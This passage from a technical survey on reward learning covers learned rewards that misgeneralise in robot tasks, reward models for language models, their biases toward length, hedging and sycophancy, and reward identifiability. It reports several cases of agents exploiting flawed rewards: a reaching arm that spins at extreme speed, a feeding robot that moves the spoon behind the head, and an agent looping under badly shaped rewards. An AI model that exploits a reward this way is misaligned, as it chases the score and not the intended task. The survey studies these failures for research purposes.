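| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding result differs from the 97.3% above, possibly because that experiment used a larger network. Larger networks steadily improved behaviour only for feeding with the largest dataset.

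The failures came from the learned reward, which in all three tasks rated the failing agent's behaviour above that of the agent trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the average ratings were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

The reaching agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive slope for speed. Because the network is piecewise linear, nothing makes this slope level off outside the data. If the learned reward includes 0.01 times the speed and speeds in the data never exceed 5, this term adds at most 0.05 there. At a speed of 500, it adds 5, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

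The feeding agent tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. In training, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions was about as informative as the distance between them. As a result, the learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved reaching but not feeding, because the signed difference is a relevant feature that the network misused.

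Scratching requires contact with the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. The network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them, even with more data or more parameters. Adding a yes/no feature for whether the robot had scratched improved performance greatly. This feature is a conjunction, like those in Objectworld, because it is true only when all three conditions hold.

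Accuracy on held-out preferences predicted these failures poorly. When the simulated person sometimes made mistakes, one reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In a comparison of network sizes, the larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the training data but further from it in the states the trained agent visited.

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show the problem, so their results do not measure how common it is. In another task, a simulated animal runs, and the reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. The learned reward for that task was roughly right with enough preferences.

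### Choosing comparisons and asking for reasons

If an irrelevant feature usually but not always accompanies reward, the exceptions can reveal what the reward depends on. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces IMPEC, a method that searches for informative trajectories. In some of the paper's test tasks, an agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water becomes still whenever the agent stops, so still water usually means the agent has arrived.

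IMPEC picks the trajectory whose position in a ranking would give the most information about the reward, then finds that position with comparison queries. Binary search can insert a trajectory into a ranking of 15 with four queries, and its position then determines how it compares with all 15. However, one wrong answer can make several of those comparisons wrong.

In the task where the agent also has to cross a row of lava, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. IMPEC had the higher average in five of six tasks, and every method did badly in the sixth. IMPEC did better mostly because the agent pursued the wrong goal in fewer runs. But each average covers only five runs, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong.

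If the correlation is perfect, as in the example with the boxes, no choice of comparisons can break it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, therefore ask for a short reason along with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory, the task description and the reason as lists of numbers φ, θ and ψ. The reward is φ · θ, and the method splits it into the part along the reason and the rest:

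r = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ)/‖ψ‖² + remainder.

Training makes the first part explain the preference and, in the stricter of two versions, also penalizes any difference between the two trajectories' remainders. For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), and let the preferred trajectory have φ = (2, 3) and the other φ = (1, 1). The first part is 2 for the preferred trajectory and 1 for the other, which agrees with the preference. The remainders are 3 and 1, so the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4. The network reduces this penalty by making the second numbers in φ more alike. If those numbers depended on colour, colour then has less influence.

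Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. An ordinary reward model for picking up the cube predicted 98% of preferences correctly before the swap and 54% after it. A model trained on two tasks, one with larger red cubes and one with larger blue cubes, reached 60%. Adding reasons for the preferences raised this to 82%, or 78% if only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason.

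The effect was larger when the models were given camera images instead of measured positions. With images, the ordinary model was right only 16.7% of the time after the swap, which is worse than guessing, because it mostly followed the colour. ReCouPLe reached 70.7% with two tasks and 96.0% with four. Giving reasons did not help in every case. In a set of four tasks based on measured positions, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the ordinary model at pulling the cube, with 86.0% against 90.7%. The experiments also used automatically generated reasons that were always correct, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

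### Teaching features to a robot

A reward can also generalise badly when distances between feature vectors do not match the differences people care about. Two movements of a robot arm may follow very different paths and both keep a cup upright and away from a laptop. A third may have nearly the same joint positions as one of them but tip the cup. As in Binaryworld, a smooth reward over raw positions and angles will wrongly give the third movement nearly the same value as the one it resembles.

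People can instead teach the feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces FERL, a method for a robot that already knows a few features and receives a physical correction from a person. The robot uses the maximum entropy model with all rewards multiplied by a factor β, which measures how well the known features explain the correction. If the estimated β is low, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person for feature traces.

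To give a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to a safe distance. The feature should fall at every step. A network φ learns this from pairs of states on the trace:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a feature instead of a reward. A trace with 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 39 × 38/2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide more than 7,000. Other terms in the training loss make the starting states of all traces similar in value to each other, and the final states similar in value to each other. The robot then adds φ to its list of features and uses the original correction to set the new weight.

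Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations using the maximum entropy method. FERL received up to ten traces and the network up to ten demonstrations, which were longer on average. In three tasks with a real robot arm, FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data. It was also closer when 12 people unfamiliar with FERL taught it the features in a simulator, while the network learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm.

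The comparison favours FERL in some ways. The true reward was a weighted sum of the known features and the missing one, as FERL assumes, and the participants knew which feature to teach. The researchers also had to train each feature on positions or orientations alone, because irrelevant correlations made learning from both difficult, so someone still has to know roughly which measurements matter. A person may not know how to demonstrate a vague feature such as comfort, and sudden limits are awkward to teach with gradual traces.

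A longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that start without any features. People teach the features one at a time, then demonstrate the whole task to show how to combine them.

### Asking which behaviours are similar

People may find it easier to judge whether two movements are similar than to isolate a feature. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. If the person picks A and P as the similar pair and leaves out N, the loss is

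max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin),

plus the same expression with A and P exchanged. Suppose the margin is 1. If d(A, P) = 4 and d(A, N) = 3, the first term is 2, so training moves A and P closer together or A and N further apart. When d(A, P) = 2 and d(A, N) = 5, the term is 0. People's judgements thus determine the distance between trajectories, which a Gaussian process with a standard kernel would compute from the original features.

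The same φ can then be used for many people with different preferences. Two people may agree that two movements are similar because both pass close to the laptop, even if one wants the robot near it and the other does not. Each person's reward is a separate small network that takes φ as input and is trained on that person's preferences.

In a simulated arm task, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people cared about only four features. With 100 similarity questions, the method predicted new preferences no better than the alternatives did, but with 1,000 it predicted them better than all of the alternatives. The alternatives that learned φ from preferences often did worse than a network with random weights, probably because they had learned irrelevant features, which are harder to unlearn than to avoid learning in the first place.

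Bobu and colleagues also collected 100 similarity judgements from each of ten people. The learned features were about twice as predictive of the true ones as random features. They also led to better predictions of each person's preferences, even when they were learned without that person's judgements. The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide which trajectories were similar when the distances to the table and the laptop both changed. To answer, they had to decide how much each distance mattered, which is part of what reward learning is meant to determine later.

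### Letting a language model choose the features

A language model can suggest which features matter without asking a person so many questions. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used GPT-4o for this in a task where a robot arm hands over a mug. The state has 19 numbers that describe the robot and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. For an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks each number j as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). The reward network then learns from demonstrations with an additional penalty,

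Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|,

where the change is random noise. The reward should therefore stay nearly the same when only an irrelevant number changes. Such a mask can discourage a reward from relying on irrelevant features like the arm's speed in the reaching task. It would not stop the feeding robot from using the signed distance to the mouth, since that number is relevant, and it cannot supply a number that the state lacks.

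The language model makes mistakes, especially when the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away". In these cases, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person meant before GPT-4o chose the numbers. GPT-5 inferred the right meaning 76% of the time.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that are relevant | Relevant numbers that are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
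| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

These mistakes are a reason to use a penalty instead of deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant. If the mask wrongly excludes a relevant number, deletion makes it a missing feature, but with a penalty the reward network can still learn from the demonstrations that it matters. In simulation, deletion worked fairly well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, while the penalty worked with both. A reward network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well.

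The study also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. It used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of test trajectories, and measured how much true reward that choice lost. The loss was 45% lower with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59% lower with perfect masks. The language model's mistakes therefore raised the loss by about a third compared with perfect masks.

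## What counts as similar for a reward model built on a language model?

A written answer has far more possible states than a robot arm described by 19 numbers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁴⁰, possible responses of 200 tokens to a single prompt. People compare thousands or millions of them. For example, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained many of its reward models on 400,000 comparisons, which cover at most 800,000 responses. A reward model therefore hardly ever scores a response from its training data.

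Counting shared tokens would be a poor way to measure how similar two responses are. "The answer is 12" differs from "The answer is 13" by one token, but at most one of them is right. It shares almost no tokens with "It comes to a dozen", which means the same thing.

### A linear reward on borrowed features

The standard design is the explicit reward model from earlier. Its reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the vector that a pretrained language model computes for a prompt x and a response y. This vector is usually several thousand numbers long:

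r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The weights w start at random values. Developers fit them to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and usually adjust the language model's parameters at the same time.

The language model is thus the feature map f, and g is linear. A linear reward failed on Objectworld because its features didn't include the right conjunction, but a language model may already have learned the features that matter from pretraining on huge amounts of text. If the two ways of saying "12" have nearly the same h, then by the Lipschitz bound for linear rewards they get nearly the same reward, even when people have judged only one of them.

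However, the language model learned h to predict text rather than judge it. Yang and colleagues tested how much h needs to change. They started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how often the reward model picked the response that people preferred. One test set resembled the training data, and another, HHH-Alignment, covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Treatment of h | Familiar data, 40,000 comparisons | Familiar data, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 |
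|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 63.9% | 63.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned with regularisation | 71.5% | 73.2% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

Ten times as many comparisons did not help when h was frozen. The frozen version applied a nonlinear function to h, so the features were probably the limit, not the form of g. This may not hold for other language models, since Razin and colleagues cite earlier reward models that kept the network frozen and were still competitive.

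Fine-tuning moves the vectors, which changes the responses that count as similar. It can also do damage. Because w is random at first, the early updates push h in arbitrary directions and can distort what pretraining learned. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the layer that predicts the next token and trained it alongside the reward:

loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text-prediction loss.

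The simplest version was also the most reliable. Its second term raises the probability of the preferred responses, so the same h must still be good enough for writing text. With 40,000 comparisons, this term added 2.7 percentage points on familiar data and 8.4 on HHH-Alignment, so most of the benefit was in generalisation. Replacing the linear layer with a nonlinear one did not help overall. On RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, a regularised 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 comparisons scored 79.5 with the linear layer and 77.6 with the nonlinear one. With 40,000 comparisons, the two were about equal.

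### Reading the reward from token probabilities

A language model can also serve as a reward model without an extra layer. Its implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability it gives to the response, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the reward is a sum, as *TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes out:

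r(x, y) = β Σₜ [log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)].

If training makes each of 20 tokens 10% more likely, the reward is β × 20 × log 1.1 ≈ 1.9β.

The sum gives a score for every step of a solution, even if people have only labelled whole solutions as right or wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this use but notes that training fits only the total for a complete response, so nothing ensures that the partial sums are accurate.

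Implicit reward models tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, even when both use the same language model, data and loss. Razin and colleagues investigated why.

An implicit model does not have to become likely to write correct answers in order to score them above wrong ones. Some had suggested that it has the harder job, because raising the reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a probability of one in a billion would rise to at most 2.7 in a billion.

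They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find in large networks. After training on 1,000 pairs of routes through ten points, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, but the implicit model generated no valid routes.

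They also ruled out two smaller differences as causes of the gap. An implicit reward subtracts a term for π_ref and depends on the vectors at every token, while an explicit one uses only the last token's vector. The gap remained when they averaged the vectors over all tokens in the explicit model or dropped π_ref from the implicit one.

### Why the exact words matter

They explain this by following a single update. If h stays fixed, preferring y⁺ to y⁻ changes the explicit reward of another response in proportion to h · (h⁺ − h⁻). This change depends only on the vectors, so a paraphrase of y⁺ gains reward if its vector is closer in direction to h⁺ than to h⁻.

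For an implicit model, the change is a sum over all pairs of positions in the two responses. Each term is the inner product of the vectors for the text before those positions, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = 1[same token] − p − p′ + q.

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. p is the probability of the other response's token at the training response's position, and p′ is the probability of the training response's token at the other response's position. q is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the product of that token's probabilities at the two positions. The terms for y⁺ have a positive sign and those for y⁻ have a negative sign.

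Suppose the model would answer a question with "yes" or "sure", each with probability 0.5, and training prefers "yes" to "no".

- For "yes", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.
- For "sure", ρ = 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The update lowers the reward of "sure" by as much as it raises the reward of "yes", even though the two words mean the same thing. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" means lowering the probability of something else. An explicit reward model doesn't have this constraint, so it can raise the rewards of both.

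Razin and colleagues also proved a stronger result for one-token responses, again with h fixed. The output layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training changes only the rows of tokens in the data. The difference in reward between two new tokens therefore never changes, and the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%. The implicit model behaves much like a tabular reward with one entry per token. An explicit model trained on the same data eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training vectors does. Real responses share many tokens, so the gap between the two models should be smaller in practice.

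### Changed wording and changed subject

In the experiment with handwritten agreement and disagreement, implicit models got about 2% of paraphrases right, which fits this account closely. In a larger experiment with ordinary data, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 comparisons of chat responses or 1,000 of maths solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the chat test set. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

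| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | new maths (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
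| Maths (RewardMATH) | maths (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat in every wording. Paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for explicit and 6.7 for implicit, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more. The drops in this table therefore do not show that implicit models are more sensitive to rewording. The implicit models already scored lower on the original test set. Razin and colleagues argue, plausibly, that new chat responses are themselves a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

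The largest gaps, on the RewardBench maths problems, are hard to interpret. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that every correct solution to these problems puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. The format may therefore account for part of the 98.8% and the 73.7%. No one has yet explained why implicit models do better on code.

Larger training sets have not removed the gap. Zhou and Li (2026) compared an explicit and an implicit model from the Tulu 3 family in *RMGAP*, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. In the test, each request has four responses in different styles, and a rewritten prompt makes one style the right choice. For example, a question about armed robbery might be rewritten to ask for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers. The explicit model chose correctly in 62.7% of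 pairs and the implicit one in 55.4%. The best reward model of any kind reached only 70.0%.

### Writing a judgement first

A generative reward model reads the prompt and one or more responses, often writes out some reasoning, and then writes a score or names the better response. In one simple version, the model is asked whether the response is good, and the reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Razin and colleagues trained this version too. It reached 71.4% on new chat and 66.6% on average across the paraphrased and translated sets, close to the explicit models. Because this reward, based on the probability of a verdict, did not share the weakness of implicit rewards, that weakness seems to come from using the probability of the response's own tokens.

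A model that reasons in writing before judging an answer can compute a feature that h lacks, for instance by redoing a calculation. But if the model only compares responses side by side, its choices may not match any reward function r(x, y), and they can depend on which response comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) therefore runs every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averages the results.

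*RRC* (2026) compares an explicit and a generative reward model, both built from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when its probabilities were used as rewards for reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this to training that teaches the model which response is better but not by how much, and describes the evidence as preliminary.

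A rubric makes the features explicit again. The reward combines judgements s₁, …, s_M on separate criteria, for example as a weighted sum. Suppose the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", and the criteria are that the response names exactly two species and that all of them live in the ocean. "Dolphin and shark" meets both criteria. "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" meets only the second. Any two responses that meet the same criteria get the same reward, whatever their length or wording. As with the conjunctions for Objectworld, people can read the features, but the reward ignores any difference between responses that the criteria don't cover.

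A reward model can judge less accurately with bad criteria than with none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3 with rubrics it had written itself. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, warn that criteria written after looking at the candidate responses may fit only those responses. Their method, ReVeR, derives the criteria from the instruction alone and scores each response separately. It was more accurate on average than rubric models that compare pairs. However, training the part that writes the criteria with reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the rubrics less faithful, so an accurate rubric model does not necessarily have the right criteria.

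### Length and hedging

The vector h also contains information that should not affect the reward, such as the response's length. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer responses, w can give weight to length, just as the reward for the spinning robot arm gave weight to speed.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five explicit reward models on school maths problems. It compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length (about 180 words), and then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older model chose correctly far more often when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, so they could score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

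All five models also penalized hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models usually rewarded a confident wrong answer more than a hedged wrong answer, although the hedged one is less misleading.

Because the reward is linear in h, some of these biases are easy to remove. Fein and colleagues average h over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and scale the difference between the averages to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every response:

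h′ = h − (p · h) p.

For example, let w = (1, −0.5) and p = (0, 1), so the second number measures length. A long correct answer with h = (3, 4) has a reward of 3 − 2 = 1, and a short wrong one with h = (2, 1) has a reward of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The correction has the same effect as setting the weight on length to zero, so the rewards become 3 and 2.

The correction greatly reduced the biases for length, hedging and the order of answers, without much effect on accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) or for the tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models. A single direction in h does not capture these two biases, possibly because they are hard to separate from real signs of quality.

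In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such biases during training. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response, and use its error to regularise the reward model. Padding and flattery could appear in a response to almost any prompt, so they do little to reduce the error. The decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic of the candidate responses with 87.7% accuracy.

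### Rewordings that should change nothing

Wu and colleagues measured the opposite fault, in which responses that ought to be similar get different rewards. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench that should not change which of two responses ranks higher, such as paraphrasing, adding quotation marks or introducing typing errors. Some were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code. Ten leading reward models, both explicit and generative, became less accurate, and in many cases did worse than guessing. Swapping the two answer formats in the maths problems reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The explicit model with the best original score lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

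They then added a smoothness condition to the training loss. For a response y with human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

With α = 10, a response that scores 4 and a paraphrase that scores 2 add a penalty of 10 × (4 − 2)² = 40. The penalty directly applies the assumption that similar states have similar rewards, but here two responses count as similar because a language model wrote one as a paraphrase of the other.

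| Test set | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | With penalty: original | With penalty: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original data but raised it on transformed data in every category except safety, which the training data did not cover. It also helped with transformations quite unlike paraphrasing. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt, a language model judge favoured the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

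The wording of the prompt also affects how a reward model ranks responses. Zhou and Li tested whether a model ranks four responses in the same order for three phrasings of one request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, kept the same order 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that wrote out a full ranking, did so only 16% of the time, although the two were almost equally accurate when comparing pairs of responses. The test is strict for both models, since swapping two nearly equal responses counts as a failure.

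### Where the designs stand

*FastGuide* (2026) describes three benchmarks now in common use. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones, RM-Bench tests whether substance outweighs style, and RewardBench 2 covers areas such as factuality, precise instructions and safety. RM-Bench uses a three-by-three grid of styles, and *RM-OPD* (2026) lists separate scores for its easy, normal and hard cells. In the hard cells, the correct response has a plainer style than the incorrect one.

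*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for many systems. Some of the scores come from other papers, so small differences mean little.

| System | Design | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | explicit | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RRM-32B | generative, trained as a reward model | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | rubric | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
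| Qwen3.5-27B | general language model as judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | judge with rubrics and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

An explicit model with 8 billion parameters is still about as good as much larger judges on these tests, and needs only one pass through the network per response. Skill-RM lets the judge look up criteria and run checks as needed, which raised its average from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting similar material into the prompt lowered the average to 81.0.

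The systems rank differently when a prompt contains many explicit instructions. On IF-RewardBench, Chen and colleagues report the rank correlation between each system's ordering of responses and the correct one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.13 for the Skywork model, 0.07 for RRM-32B, 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.52 for Skill-RM. Without ties, a correlation of 0.13 means that about 57% of pairs are in the right order. Whether a response follows an instruction can depend on a single word or a count, which may barely affect h.

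*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar split. Its rubric method scored 81.9 on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork model. The Skywork model led on safety, 96.7 to 72.4, and on average across three benchmarks, 90.3 to 87.2. The paper attributes the Skywork model's lead on safety to training data collected for that purpose.

Part of that lead could also come from the benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) identifies simple features that predict which response is labelled as better in RewardBench 2. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label correctly every time they appeared. A reward model could therefore score well there by recognising an apology, without judging whether the request was dangerous.

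## How can one tell whether the learned reward is right where there were no data?

A learned reward can fit its data and still be wrong elsewhere, just as a reward model can do well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. This is partly because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. The simplest, which Ng and Russell had to rule out, is a reward of 0 everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

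### Different rewards, same behaviour

Less trivial examples come from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

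[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel. As the path gets longer, the first remaining term shrinks to 0, leaving −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Other additions can change the best policy. In an example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If moves towards the goal earn an extra 3, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent does best by repeating them and never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment with the same fault, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back also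 loses 3, and the two steps earn 2 − 4 = −2, as they did originally.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity the maximum entropy model leaves. For any observed policy π and any function v(s), the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy. On a 32-by-32 grid with five actions, there are 5,120 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 4,096 independent numbers. That leaves 1,024 free, one for each cell.

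If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this case to show that a perfect fit does not mean the learner has recovered the reward. The paper also proves that all rewards that fit perfectly give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment stays the same.

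The true reward and a reward equal to the log-probability of the expert's actions can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose an expert nearly always takes the left door because the room behind it has a reward of 10. The log-probability reward favors turning left regardless of what is behind the door. If the two rooms swap places, an agent with the true reward turns right, but an agent with the log-probability reward still turns left.

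GenPQR, the method in that paper, selects one reward by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The analyst chooses the weights μ and the value g. For the driver who takes route 3 on 60% of trips and routes 1 and 2 on 20% each, different conditions give different rewards:

| Condition | Route 3 | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (log-probabilities) | −0.51 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
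| Route 1 has reward 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| The average reward is 0 | 0.73 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

All three rows predict the same trips, so choosing among them requires some other basis. For medical decisions, the paper suggests using historical data on patients' outcomes under standard care. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a least-squares solution, which is another convention.

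Behaviour in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their discount factors or transitions differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines this idea.

### What a reward over state features rules out

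If the reward depends only on the current state, it usually can't be the log-probability reward, which depends on the action. The restriction also removes an ambiguity in rewards that depend on the next state, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Raising the reward for reaching the first by 5 and lowering the reward for reaching the second by 5 leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the probability of reaching the first state later rises to 90%, the same change raises the expected reward by 4.

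They also show that the restriction limits shaping but does not eliminate it. For example, a potential of k in every state adds the constant (γ − 1)k to every reward, so the reward still depends only on the state. In a task that never ends, this constant does not change which policy is optimal.

A more troublesome case is an agent on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one leaves its choices unchanged. If the agent starts on black, each pair of steps adds c + γ(−c/γ) = 0 to the discounted total. If it starts on white, the total changes by −c/γ whatever it does, so no demonstration can reveal c. If the agent can also stay where it is, c affects its choices, because it earns the extra c at every step it stays on a black square.

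Cao and colleagues give the general condition under which the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if the agent could go to either from the same state. When outcomes are certain, the policy determines the reward exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The same holds for random outcomes if the available actions differ enough in their effects. Objectworld meets the condition, since the agent can stay put or move to any neighbouring cell.

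Features narrow the choice further. If f(s) doesn't include a square's colour, black and white squares with the same features must have the same reward, which rules out the chessboard pattern. But if the true reward isn't a function of those features, this restriction rules it out too.

These results also assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, which demonstrations don't provide. Skalse and colleagues warn that in states very different from those in the training environment, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rewards that fit the demonstrations.

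A preference for smoothness selects one reward from many that fit the data equally well, so the smoothness of the selected reward is not evidence that it is right. In the Binaryworld example, a Gaussian process that fitted 511 patterns exactly predicted the wrong sign for the last one at every length scale. Evidence that the true reward is smooth has to come from outside the fit, such as from knowledge of the task or tests on new states.

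### What comparisons leave open

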